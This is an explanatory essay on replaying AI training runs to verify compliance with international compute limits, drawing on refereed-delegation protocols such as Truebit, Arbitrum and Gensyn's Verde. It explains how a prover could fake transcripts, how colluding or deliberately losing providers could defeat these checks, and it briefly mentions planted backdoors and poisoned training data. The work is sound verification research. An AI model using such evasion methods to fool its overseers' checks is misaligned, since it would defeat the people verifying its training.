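# Verification protocols from decentralized machine learning as precedents for replaying training runs under AI agreements

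## What is governance replay, and why look to decentralized networks for precedents?

Governance replay is a proposed way of checking how an AI developer trained a model. The developer declares what it did, and an inspector reruns part of the computation to see whether the result matches. Researchers have proposed it mainly for international agreements that would limit the training of large AI models, where each government would want evidence that the others were complying. Engineers have separately built a similar check for commercial networks in which people buy computing power from strangers over the internet and want to know that they got the computation they paid for. Whether this check could also work between rival states depends on how similar the two problems are.

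*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that gives an idea of what replay would have to check. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication.) Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a little below current practice. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A finished model contains no record of how long its training took, so a developer who exceeded the limit could declare a lower number, and someone has to test that declaration.

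### A training run as a chain of steps

A neural network can be treated as a long list of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of training examples, computes the model's outputs, measures how wrong they are, and works out how much each weight contributed to the error. A rule called the optimizer then adjusts the weights. Most optimizers also store information from earlier steps. The popular Adam optimizer, for example, keeps running averages of past corrections, which take up twice as much space as the weights.

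A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights together with the optimizer's internal values. Write C0 for the checkpoint at the start, D0 for the first batch of data, and M for everything that stays fixed: the code, the settings (such as how large each adjustment may be) and the random seed, a number from which the program derives all its "random" choices. Then one step of training is a function F:

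C1 = F(C0, D0, M)

The next step computes C2 from C1 and D1, and so on to the end of the run. Because each checkpoint contains everything the next step needs from earlier steps, an inspector can check the middle of the run without replaying it from the start. Given C500, the next hundred batches in order, and M, an inspector can compute C600 and compare it with the checkpoint the developer saved. The stretch between two saved checkpoints is called a segment.

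The inspector needs the batch order, the optimizer's values and the random seed to replay the run exactly. Changing the order of the batches changes the resulting weights. If the optimizer's values are missing, the first adjustment after the restart is wrong. The inspector needs the seed to reproduce the starting weights and any later step that involves a random choice.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

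An inspector who asks for C500 after the fact needs to know that the developer did not make it up last night. The standard tool for this is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits whether the input is a word or a terabyte. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. So the developer can publish the hash today and produce the file next year, and the inspector can confirm that it is the same file. Used like this, the hash is a commitment. It binds the developer without revealing the contents, provided that the contents are hard to guess. (If they are easy to guess, the usual remedy is to add a secret random string before hashing.)

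A long run has many checkpoints, and a developer can commit to all of them at once with a Merkle tree. Suppose the developer saves four, C1 to C4, with hashes h1 to h4. The developer hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. Hashing h12 and h34 together gives a single root, which is all the developer sends to the inspector.

Later the inspector asks for C3. The developer hands over C3 along with h4 and h12. The inspector hashes C3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and checks that the result equals the root. A match proves that C3 was the third item in the original set, and the inspector sees only hashes of the other three checkpoints. The proof takes two extra hashes for four checkpoints and would take twenty for a million, since each doubling of the set adds one.

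A commitment fixes what the developer claimed and when, but it isn't evidence that the claim was true, because the developer can commit to arbitrary data as easily as to a real checkpoint. To find out whether C3 follows from C2, somebody has to do the computation.

### The replay proposal

The idea of doing this for AI agreements goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which also supplied much of the field's vocabulary. The prover is the party whose computation is being checked, and the verifier is the party that demands evidence. Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", meaning one that is willing to break the rules only if it can still appear compliant.

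Replay was one part of a larger scheme. Chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory, and governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. A training transcript would record the code, settings, seed, ordered data and checkpoints of each run. It could be checked against the hashes, because it would have to lead to weights that a chip had actually held.

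Shavit gives four reasons not to repeat the entire training run. The prover would refuse to hand over its data and weights, the repeat would take as much compute as the original, small differences in hardware behaviour would make the two runs diverge, and a prover might construct a false transcript that still ended at the right weights. To reduce the compute, Shavit borrowed from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for proving who trained a model. The verifier re-executes only some segments and accepts each one if the result is close enough to the saved checkpoint. To keep the data and weights secret, Shavit proposed a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.

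1. During training, the prover saves the transcript.
2. The prover sends the verifier hashes of its contents.
3. The verifier chooses which segments to check.
4. The prover loads the data for those segments into the trusted cluster, which hashes them and compares the hashes with the earlier ones.
5. The cluster re-executes each segment and outputs only "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.

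The false transcript is the hardest of the four problems. Shavit suggests that the prover commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it cannot yet know what weights the chips will record. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data during training. By 2023, attacks had already defeated the original proof-of-learning checks, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem. It was also unclear how much overhead verification would add. Each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes, and Shavit expected the resources needed to run the scheme to grow in proportion to the total computation inspected. A prover would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent.

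Later reports kept the core of this idea but changed the emphasis. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call it "partial re-running" and use it to help account for chip time. A data center shows what its chips were doing, the verifier spot-checks that account, and the hours left unexplained must be too few for a forbidden run. They estimated that developers could start keeping full transcripts within a year, whereas re-running would take one to five years to develop and a mutually trusted data center one to six. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise build one of their main schemes around a data center that both sides have vetted and that can compute on secret data without exposing it.

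*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between faithful and unique declarations more sharply than Shavit does. A declaration is faithful if running the declared program gives the declared results. It is unique if nobody could feasibly have produced it except by running that program. Re-executing random segments tests faithfulness, but uniqueness needs additional constraints, such as proof that the starting weights were random. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which constraints would be enough.

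A fairly small group of researchers still proposes this idea. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements, three of which include re-running declared workloads. Two of those come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, and the third is the RAND paper. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or to face serious attempts to break them, which is a good reason to look at people who have built something similar.

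### Buying computation from strangers

A decentralized machine-learning network is a marketplace in which anyone with suitable hardware can sell computing time and anyone with a model to train or run can buy it. The company Gensyn, in its announcement *Verde*, describes one that would include everything from data centers to MacBooks. The sellers, or providers, are strangers to the buyer, and some will cheat. *Verde*, the research paper behind that announcement (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), describes a lazy provider that stops training early and returns a half-finished model. It also describes a malicious provider that tampers with the training data or plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off.

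The buyer is in much the same position as a treaty verifier. Someone else owns the hardware, the buyer can place little trust in the seller's word, and the finished model does not show how it was trained. Repeating the job would check the work, but a buyer with enough hardware to do that would not have needed to hire anyone. In Gensyn's view, a trusted middleman does not help much either. If the middleman repeats every job, the cost becomes untenable, and if it admits only suppliers it has vetted, the network loses the many small suppliers it was meant to attract.

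Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware can both verify a computation, but both have drawbacks in an open market for computing. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. These proofs take too much computation to be practical for large jobs. According to Arun and colleagues, even the best cryptographic proof systems need at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself, and proving a single training step of a small model with 125 million weights took about 15 minutes. Trusted hardware is a chip with a sealed area that runs only approved code and signs a statement of what it ran. It is far faster, but the buyer has to trust the chip's maker, and a market open to laptops can't realistically require every seller to own such a chip.

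The designers therefore turned to refereed delegation, in which the buyer gives the same job to two or more providers and a referee with very little computing power settles any disagreement. Blockchain engineers already used a related method. Systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism process transactions away from the main blockchain and accept the results unless someone challenges them, and a challenge is settled by re-running one small step. Verde, by researchers at Gensyn, New York University and the research arm of the investment firm a16z crypto, adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. It estimates the total computation at less than ten times that of the job alone, which is far more than Shavit's standard of 1 or 20 percent allows but far less than 10,000 times.

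The two literatures have a common origin in proof-of-learning. Shavit built on this method, while Arun and colleagues considered it but rejected it because it lacks rigorous guarantees and others had broken it in practice. They wanted honest runs to agree exactly, whereas governance researchers had mostly settled for approximate agreement plus extra tests.

Governance researchers have begun to notice protocols from decentralized machine learning. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, sets out a design for monitoring AI data centers between hostile states and lists Verde among its prior work. It cites Verde for getting identical results from different hardware, in a passage about devices from rival countries checking each other's outputs. The passage doesn't mention the other half of Verde, its procedure for settling disputes,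 and it remains to be seen whether that is also worth borrowing.

That depends on five assumptions that are easy to satisfy in a marketplace. The first is that at least one provider is honest. Verde, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, guarantees the right answer if one is, but if all of them lie, the referee accepts a wrong answer. A buyer can always hire another provider, but it is less clear who the honest party would be when a state trains its own model on its own chips. The second is that everyone agrees on the program, because the buyer writes it and every provider runs the same one. Under an agreement, the prover would write it, perhaps intending to deceive. The third is that honest providers get results that are identical down to the bit, so any difference proves that somebody cheated or failed. The fourth is that a penalty can be enforced. Typically a cheating provider forfeits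 a deposit, called a stake, but no great power is likely to leave a deposit with its rival. The fifth is that there are no secrets to protect. Verde's referee can see the model's structure, starting weights and training data, which are much the same things that a government would refuse to show.

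## How can a weak referee settle a dispute about a huge computation?

Suppose two providers run the same training job and return different models. At least one model must be wrong, but the buyer can't repeat the job to find out which. In refereed delegation, a referee asks both providers about intermediate points in the job, narrows their disagreement to a single step, and runs only that step.

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, trace the idea to theoretical work from the late 1980s onwards. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum made it efficient enough for real software in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), with a fuller account in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). Their prototype, Quin, handled ordinary Windows programs, and they tested it on live cloud servers.

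### Finding the disputed step

The protocol treats a computer as a machine that moves from one state to the next with each instruction, such as adding two numbers. A state is everything the machine holds at one moment, including all its memory. If the program is deterministic, each state always leads to the same next state, so the starting state determines everything that follows.

The two providers, A and B, start from the same state, because the buyer specified it, but end in different ones. There must therefore be a step that they start in the same state and finish in different states. At least one of them got that step wrong, since a deterministic step has only one correct result.

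To find the step where the providers diverge, the referee needs a compact way to compare states. Each provider builds a Merkle tree over the machine's memory and uses the root as a hash of the entire state. The referee first asks both for the hash of the final state. If the hashes match, there is no dispute. If they differ, the referee asks for the hash of the state halfway through the job. If those hashes match, the providers diverge in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee then checks the midpoint of that half and continues in the same way.

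Suppose that the job takes a million steps, and that B secretly changes a number in memory at step 700,000. The first five rounds go like this:

| Round | Both send the hash after step | Result | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | match | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | differ | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | match | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | match | 687,500 to 750,000 |
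| 5 | 718,750 | differ | 687,500 to 718,750 |

After at most 20 rounds, only step 700,000 is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A job twice as long would need one more round.

The referee needs fewer rounds if it asks for more hashes in each one. With 100 evenly spaced hashes, the first round narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps, the second to 100 and the third to one. Each provider then sends 300 hashes instead of 20, still only about 10 kilobytes. Verde takes this approach and reports that sending all the hashes for a stretch at once is more efficient, since there are fewer than 100 of them.

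The providers do more work than the referee because they must return to earlier states and hash them. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, Nehab and Teixeira (2022) point out that providers can limit this work by keeping a copy of the state at the start of the disputed stretch. Since that stretch halves each time, they rerun half the job, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, which adds up to at most one extra run.

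### Checking one step

The referee now has one hash that both providers accept, for the state just before the disputed step, and two rival hashes for the state just after it. It doesn't have the state itself, which may be too large for it to store. But one instruction reads and writes only a few words of memory, so Provider A sends those words with a Merkle proof for each. The referee checks the proofs against the agreed hash, carries out the instruction, and computes the new root. A wins if this root equals the hash it claimed, and otherwise B wins.

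For a memory of a billion words, each proof contains about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. Designers can shrink the proofs further by choosing a suitable machine. The developers of the blockchain system Arbitrum designed one for disputes, and their forum post *Introducing Arbitrum, a new layer 2 solution* reported that its proofs usually took about 200 bytes.

### What the protocol guarantees

The referee accepts the correct output if at least one provider follows the rules and answers in time, whatever the other providers do. This guarantee holds only if the program is deterministic, everyone agrees on the program and the starting state, nobody can find two different states with the same hash, and the referee also follows the rules.

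Suppose that A is honest, so every hash it sends describes a state that the program really reaches. The referee only moves the start of the disputed stretch to a point where A and B agree, so the state at the start is always correct. A and B always disagree about the state at the end, and A is right. When one step remains, it therefore begins in a correct state, and A's claim is what the instruction really produces. A can prove this, and B could prove its claim only by faking a hash.

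B may lie during the search. After tampering at step 700,000, B could send the honest hash for step 750,000 instead of its own. The search would then move to the steps after 750,000, where B would have to explain how a correct state led to its wrong final answer. B could also dispute an early state that it had computed correctly, but then it would have to defend a false state. The referee catches B either way, though B's lies can change the step at which this happens. B also can't withdraw an answer, because the referee keeps each hash as a boundary for the next round.

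With more than two providers, a dishonest one can lose a dispute on purpose. In the original protocol, a provider commits at the outset only to its final state, so it can announce the correct final hash and then lie during the search. An honest provider therefore can't rely on anyone else to defend the answer they share. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's sequential version for many providers eliminates at least one liar at a time, which becomes slow if one attacker poses as hundreds of participants (a Sybil attack).

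To fix this, Nehab and Teixeira have each participant commit to its whole history before the search begins. The participant makes its state hashes the leaves of another Merkle tree, in order, and sends the root. At each halving, it must reveal the two hashes beneath the current one, and the referee checks that they combine correctly. This prevents participants from making up answers during the search and lets any of them safely defend a shared history.

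Hashing the state after every instruction would be very slow, so they first hashed it at wide intervals, then at finer intervals only within the disputed stretch. In their test, a job of about 10 billion instructions took 109 seconds without hashing and 250 seconds with the first set of hashes. One honest participant defeated 300 dishonest ones in 128 minutes.

This method fails if every provider is dishonest. If they all return the same wrong answer, no dispute begins. If they return different wrong answers, the referee rejects all but one and accepts the one that remains. Suppose A and B both tamper with step 300,000 in the same way, and B tampers again at step 700,000. The referee checks only step 700,000, rejects B and accepts A's false result. Hiring more providers therefore helps only if they are unlikely to fail together. Arun and colleagues warn that providers may share a fault without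 colluding, for instance by using the same data center.

Self-interest may be enough to keep the one reliable provider honest. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman suggest that protocols of this kind often keep their guarantees when both sides are self-interested but want opposite outcomes. As evidence, they cite commercial systems in which telling the truth is profitable. This is encouraging for agreements between rivals, but only where the rivals want opposite outcomes in the dispute at hand.

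### Putting the referee on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also run small programs called smart contracts. Every computer in the network has to repeat the work, which makes the result hard to falsify but limits how much the network can compute. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) compared Ethereum's computing power to that of a typical smartphone. Such a blockchain is a natural choice for a weak referee, because everyone trusts its results but it can do very little computation.

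Their system, Truebit, gives a job to one participant, the Solver, who publishes an answer. Anyone may check the answer and become the Challenger if they find an error. The Solver then posts hashes of evenly spaced states of the computation, and the Challenger names the first one that differs from its own. They repeat this on the stretch between that state and the one before it until one step remains, which the Ethereum network checks. Whoever fails to respond in time loses immediately.

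Teutsch and Reitwießner illustrate the approach with matrix multiplication, which is also the main operation in neural networks. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many smaller products. A Challenger who thinks an entry is wrong names it and lists the running totals that lead to a different value. The Solver must then point to a total that doesn't follow from the one before it. The referee can check this with one multiplication and one addition, whereas multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications.

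Arbitrum began with a similar game. *Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) describes a design in which the creator of a contract names a set of managers to watch over it. If all the managers sign a result, the blockchain accepts it at once. If only one signs, the result stays pending for a set time, during which any other manager may challenge it. If one does, the manager who made the claim splits it into two halves, the challenger picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single instruction.

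In Arbitrum, the blockchain doesn't accept a challenged result even when the manager defending it wins the game, because the challenger may have lost on purpose. A cheat could publish a false result and have an accomplice challenge it and play badly. The winner therefore has to submit the result again, which gives an honest manager another chance to object. This means an honest manager can always block a false result, though a malicious one can delay a true result.

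### Running the job once and waiting for objections

In Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's refereed delegation, every provider runs the whole job, so the buyer always has at least two answers to compare. Truebit and Arbitrum instead use optimistic verification, in which one party runs the job and its answer stands unless somebody objects. This is cheaper because nobody routinely pays for a second run, but an answer may go unchallenged only because nobody checked it.

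The guarantee therefore depends on at least one honest party who has the program and data, reruns the computation, and objects before the deadline. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it unrealistic to expect anyone in a large public network to do this for free, so Truebit pays people to check and takes deposits from participants.

Governance replay looks more like optimistic verification than refereed delegation, because the state would run the job only once. The challenger, however, needs access to whatever it is checking. Arbitrum can hide a contract's code and data from the blockchain, which stores only hashes, but the managers still see everything. Truebit needs to make public only the disputed parts of a computation, but the Challenger must be able to run all of it. These protocols can therefore hide a secret from the referee but not from the challenger, and a state would care at least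 as much about hiding it from a rival in that role.

An optimistic system also needs a time limit for challenges. The best-known examples are the optimistic rollups Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, which together secured more than $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). The major rollups allow roughly seven days for challenges.

The window lasts a week because, as Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) explain in *Dave*, designers usually assume that an attacker might be able to keep an honest party's messages off the blockchain for up to that long. With a shorter window, the attacker could block every objection until time ran out. The time it takes to check the transactions has little to do with the window's length.

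The attacker could also block messages during the game, making an honest player miss a deadline. Allowing a week for every move would prevent this, but a game of 20 rounds might then last 20 weeks or more. Several designs instead give each player a total time allowance, much like a chess clock, which can cover one long delay or many short ones.

The rollups have handled disputes differently. An early version of Optimism had no bisection. According to Nehab and Teixeira, Ethereum had to repeat the whole of a challenged computation, which ruled out anything too large for Ethereum to run. By 2024 Optimism had adopted a bisection game in which anyone could attack or defend any claim, and each move required a deposit. Arbitrum's newer protocol, BoLD, has participants commit to their histories and lets honest players contest all the false claims at once. According to Nehab and colleagues, this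 settles a dispute within one additional challenge period, but the honest side needs enough money and computing power to contest them all simultaneously.

### Why these games do not fit neural networks

All of these games work best on a processor that executes one instruction at a time and changes a few words of memory with each one. Neural network training works very differently. *Proof-of-Useful-Work as Dual-Purpose Mechanism for Blockchain and AI* (2019) judged that Truebit's game was probably inadequate for machine learning because its security weakened as the computation and the data grew.

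Suppose first that the game counts a whole training step as one step. For a model with 8 billion weights, stored at four bytes each, the weights take up 32 gigabytes and the Adam optimizer's running averages another 64. A training step can change nearly all of these numbers, so a provider can't prove the step by sending a few words of memory. The referee would need the full 96 gigabytes and a machine that can train the model. Even hashing the state takes around 15 seconds for a model of this size on an ordinary processor, according to Arun and colleagues.

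The game could instead go all the way down to individual instructions. The number of rounds would be manageable, because halving reduces even 10²⁴ operations to one in 80 rounds. But the graphics processors that train neural networks carry out huge numbers of operations at the same time, and not all processors follow the same order, so the providers would have no single sequence of states to compare.

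They could create one by simulating a simple processor, as Nehab and Teixeira did, but that simulator ran only about 94 million instructions per second. If each floating-point operation took one instruction, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take more than 300 million years at that speed. A blockchain would also be an awkward referee, since Ethereum's virtual machine has no native support for floating-point arithmetic.

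The guarantee also assumes that honest providers always get the same result, and on ordinary AI hardware they may not. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. Two honest providers training a model on different graphics processors could easily return different weights. The referee would trace the difference to the first operation that they rounded differently and convict at least one of them of cheating. Nehab and Teixeira avoided this problem because their simulator produces the same states on any computer.

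## How does Verde find the one disputed operation in a training run?

Verde narrows a dispute to a single operator, a computation that takes one or more arrays of numbers, called tensors, and produces new ones. Matrix multiplication is the most common example. A whole training step is too much for a weak referee to check, and searching through individual instructions doesn't work on chips that carry out thousands of them at once. Two graphics processors may do the arithmetic inside an operator differently, but both have to finish it before they can use its result. Everyone can therefore put the operators of a training step in the same order, which gives the referee a list to search.

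Phase 1 of Verde's search finds the first training step on which the providers differ, and Phase 2 finds the first operator within that step on which they differ. According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, an earlier protocol called Agatha searched a neural network's operators in this way, but only for inference, which means running a finished model. Agatha avoided rounding differences by using fixed-point numbers, which cover too narrow a range for training. Verde keeps floating-point numbers and uses RepOps, a library of reproducible operators, to make honest runs match bit for bit.

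The buyer first specifies the job: the model as a graph of operators in a standard format such as ONNX, the starting weights, the training data, the optimizer, and settings such as the batch size. Each provider runs the job and returns its result or a hash of it. If there are more than two providers, Verde treats those with the same answer as one provider and settles the remaining disputes between two providers at a time.

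### Phase 1: finding the training step

Providers record only a few checkpoints during training and fill in the gaps later, only if there is a dispute. It would be simpler for each provider to hash its state after every step, so that the referee could look for the first mismatch, but this is slow. At the 15 seconds per hash that Arun and colleagues measured for a model with 8 billion weights, a run of 160,000 steps would need 28 days of hashing.

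Suppose that providers A and B each record 20 checkpoints in those 160,000 steps, one every 8,000 steps, and that B cheats at step 101,307. Their hashes match at step 96,000 and differ at step 104,000. The referee asks both to go back to their checkpoint at step 96,000 and re-run the next 8,000 steps, this time recording a checkpoint every 400. They then repeat this twice on ever shorter segments:

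| Round | Steps each provider re-runs | Spacing of checkpoints | Last match | First difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 8,000 | 96,000 | 104,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 400 | 101,200 | 101,600 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 101,300 | 101,320 |
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 101,306 | 101,307 |

Each provider re-runs 8,420 steps in total, or 5.3% of the job. If the original training took 30 days, that is about 38 hours. Each also sends around 80 hashes, totaling less than 3 kilobytes. The referee has done no training and has only compared hashes.

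With N checkpoints per round, the providers re-run 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on of the job, which never exceeds 1/(N − 1). Recording 100 checkpoints instead of 20 cuts this share from about 5% to about 1%. The halving search that Nehab and Teixeira describe can require up to a full extra run, because its providers keep only one saved state at a time. Verde's providers spend less time on disputes but need more storage.

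Arun and colleagues put this storage at a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints of the 8-billion-weight model, and a few terabytes for 100. These figures count only the weights, at four bytes each. A usable checkpoint also includes Adam's running averages, so it needs 12 bytes per weight, three times as much.

The paper gives no figures for the largest models. The following calculation applies the same 12 bytes to a model with a trillion weights and assumes that hashing time grows in proportion to size:

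| | 8 billion weights | 1 trillion weights (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 96 gigabytes | 12 terabytes |
| 20 checkpoints | 1.9 terabytes | 240 terabytes |
| 100 checkpoints | 9.6 terabytes | 1,200 terabytes |
| Hashing one checkpoint on one machine | 15 seconds | 31 minutes |

Each re-run in a dispute needs room for another set of temporary checkpoints, but 240 terabytes would fit on ten large hard drives, so storage is unlikely to rule out Verde for a model of this size. The hashing time is also manageable, since a provider can divide the tensors among many machines and hash them while training continues.

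### Phase 2: finding the operator

Both providers now accept the state before step 101,307 and disagree about the state after it. Verde breaks this step into operators.

The step consists of the forward pass, which computes the model's outputs; the backward pass, which traces the error back through the network to individual weights; and the optimizer's update. Standard software can derive the backward pass from the forward pass, so the buyer doesn't have to write it. Verde combines all three into one graph, where each node is an operator and each connection shows that one node uses another's output. Verde sorts the nodes so that each one comes after those it depends on.

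For a toy model with a single weight matrix W, the graph might look like this (leaving out the nodes that only load data):

| Node | Part of the step | Operation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward pass | Multiply | W, example x | Model's output y |
| 2 | Backward pass | Find how the error depends on y | y, correct answer | g |
| 3 | Backward pass | Multiply | g, x | Gradient G (how the error depends on W) |
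| 4 | Optimizer | Update the running averages | G, old averages | New averages |
| 5 | Optimizer | Adjust the weights | W, new averages | New W |

For every node, a provider records:

- the nodes that supply its inputs
- the nodes that use its outputs
- the operation and its settings
- a hash of each input tensor
- a hash of each output tensor

The provider then hashes each record and makes these node hashes the leaves of a Merkle tree. The root of this tree is the checkpoint hash that the provider sent in Phase 1.

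Because the Phase 1 hash is this root, B has to send the same list of nodes in Phase 2 that it committed to in Phase 1. The referee checks this by rebuilding the tree from each provider's list and comparing its root with that provider's Phase 1 hash. If the hash covered only the new weights, B could tamper with the weights and then send an honest list that doesn't lead to them. The two providers' lists would match, and the referee would find nothing to check. The root still commits B to the new state of the model, because the list's outputs include the updated weights and running averages.

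Hashing the node records takes longer than the 15 seconds estimated earlier, which covers only the weights and Adam's values. The node records also include every intermediate tensor, with results for each example in the batch. Providers need to hash them only at steps where they record a checkpoint, about 80 of the 160,000 steps in the example.

The referee then looks for the first node hash that differs between the lists, each of which would take up 320 kilobytes for a step with 10,000 operators. A and B each send their full record for that node, and the referee checks each record against its hash.

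### How the referee decides who is right

The records can differ in the graph's structure, an input hash, or an output hash. The referee has to run an operator only if the providers agree on the structure and inputs but report different outputs.

A difference in structure means that somebody ran the wrong program. For instance, B might have replaced Adam with an optimizer that needs less compute, or connected two nodes incorrectly. The referee has the buyer's specification and can check which record follows it.

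If an input differs, the referee traces it to its source. Suppose B began the step with a different W from the one it had at the end of step 101,306. Both providers have accepted the Merkle root for that step, so the referee asks each for a proof that its W belongs to that tree, and only A can give one. Or suppose B used a false g in node 3. Node 3 is the first node on which the providers differ, so they agree about node 2, and its record contains the correct hash of g. If the disputed input is a training example, the referee can compare it with the buyer's data. This comparison could catch a provider that poisons the training data, and it doesn't require the referee to run any part of the model.

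In the remaining case, A and B agree on g and x but report different values for the output G. The referee obtains g and x from the providers, checks them against the agreed hashes, and does the multiplication itself. According to Arun and colleagues, computing one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The largest operator in most language models is a matrix multiplication in the attention layers, which relate each position in a text to the others. The referee can split it into matrix-by-vector multiplications that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory. If that is still too much, the providers can continue the search inside the operator. Truebit's game for matrices, which ends with one multiplication and one addition, would work for this if both providers add up the terms in the same order.

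### What the referee must hold, and what it can miss

The referee computes very little, but it needs access to the program to check the graph's structure, the starting weights to confirm where the run began, and the training data to settle disputes about examples. In a marketplace, the buyer supplies all of this and may also act as the referee. Gensyn's announcement of Verde also mentions a smart contract or a jury of verifiers as possible referees.

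How much this reveals depends on the job. If training starts from scratch, the starting weights are random and reveal nothing. If the job is to fine-tune an existing model, the starting weights are that finished model, which its owner may want to keep secret. A dispute about an output reveals more, because the tensors that the referee needs may include weights from the middle of the run. In principle, the referee could hold only Merkle roots of the starting weights and data and request individual items as needed. Arun and colleagues don't develop this option, and their referee has full access to the starting weights and data.

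As with earlier forms of refereed delegation, Verde's guarantee fails if every provider is dishonest. If their answers differ, the protocol still proves all but one of them wrong, but it accepts the remaining provider's false answer. The referee might notice this if, for example, it recomputes the disputed operator and gets a result that matches neither provider's.

### Deployment for inference

Gensyn has so far deployed Verde mainly to check evaluations of AI models. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a system in which an AI model grades answers or settles questions. Other systems of this kind often depend on closed services such as GPT-5, whose owners can update the model without telling anyone. In Judge, several providers run the same evaluation, and if their results differ, Verde finds the operator that caused the difference. In the first demonstration, AI models bet on the answer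 to a reasoning problem as evidence appeared piece by piece, and Judge decided which answer was right.

Before a model runs in Judge, a compiler translates its graph into operations that the software can execute. Unlike in the toy graph, these operations may not match the nodes one to one, because the compiler can split one node into several operations or merge several nodes into one. The ONNX operator Gemm, for example, can become a transposition, a multiplication and an addition. Gensyn's compiler labels each new operation with the number of the original node, so that a disagreement during execution can be traced to a node in the graph that everyone accepted.

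The version of Verde that Gensyn describes for production also differs from the research paper. Providers commit to every training step and combine these commitments in a second Merkle tree covering the whole run. Like Nehab and Teixeira's commitment to a full history, this should prevent a provider from announcing the correct final result and then losing the dispute on purpose. But it requires hashing at every step, which the design in the paper was meant to avoid. That may be practical for a short evaluation, but it would be much harder for a long training run.

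"Production" is also somewhat overstated, because Gensyn lists Judge on its website as an application on its public test network. The same list includes RL Swarm, a framework for reinforcement learning on many people's computers. In its current developer documentation, Gensyn has archived RL Swarm with other products it no longer actively maintains, and says that no official swarms are running.

The main tool in that documentation is the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), which runs language models so that the same inputs give the same outputs on any supported hardware. Each run produces a receipt containing hashes of the model's configuration, the prompt, the settings and the output. Ortega, Decker and Boneville distinguish two ways of checking the receipt in *Introducing REE*. Validation confirms only that the receipt is internally consistent, while verification repeats the whole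 job on the checker's own hardware and compares the outputs. REE uses the reproducible operators from the Verde project but doesn't need its dispute game, because the checker has enough compute to repeat the whole job.

According to Gensyn's release notes from April 2026, REE ran only inference, and the overhead of reproducible runs had fallen by a factor of three. The release could also split a model across several graphics processors, which raised the maximum model size to 72 billion weights. The current release, version 0.8.0, has the same maximum and still runs only inference.

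One commercial use is Delphi, Gensyn's market for betting on future events. A market's creator chooses in advance the AI model that will decide the outcome. The Block reports in *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* that the model's weights can't then change, and that anyone can use REE to repeat the model's reasoning. Delphi now runs on Gensyn's main network, and in *Building Delphi*, Gensyn offers partner markets settlement through REE.

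In these deployments, an honestly produced receipt can fail verification because the software has since changed. REE version 0.6.0 altered the exact output of one normalisation operator, version 0.7.0 changed how some models split text into tokens, and version 0.8.0 changed some calculations for texts longer than 256 tokens. Gensyn advises people to verify an old receipt with the version that produced it. An inspector replaying a training run from two years ago would also need the exact software from that time. The inspector would have to trust that software too, but Gensyn distributes REE's compiler and reproducible operators as proprietary programs without source code. A government would probably insist on seeing the code before using it to determine whether a rival had cheated.

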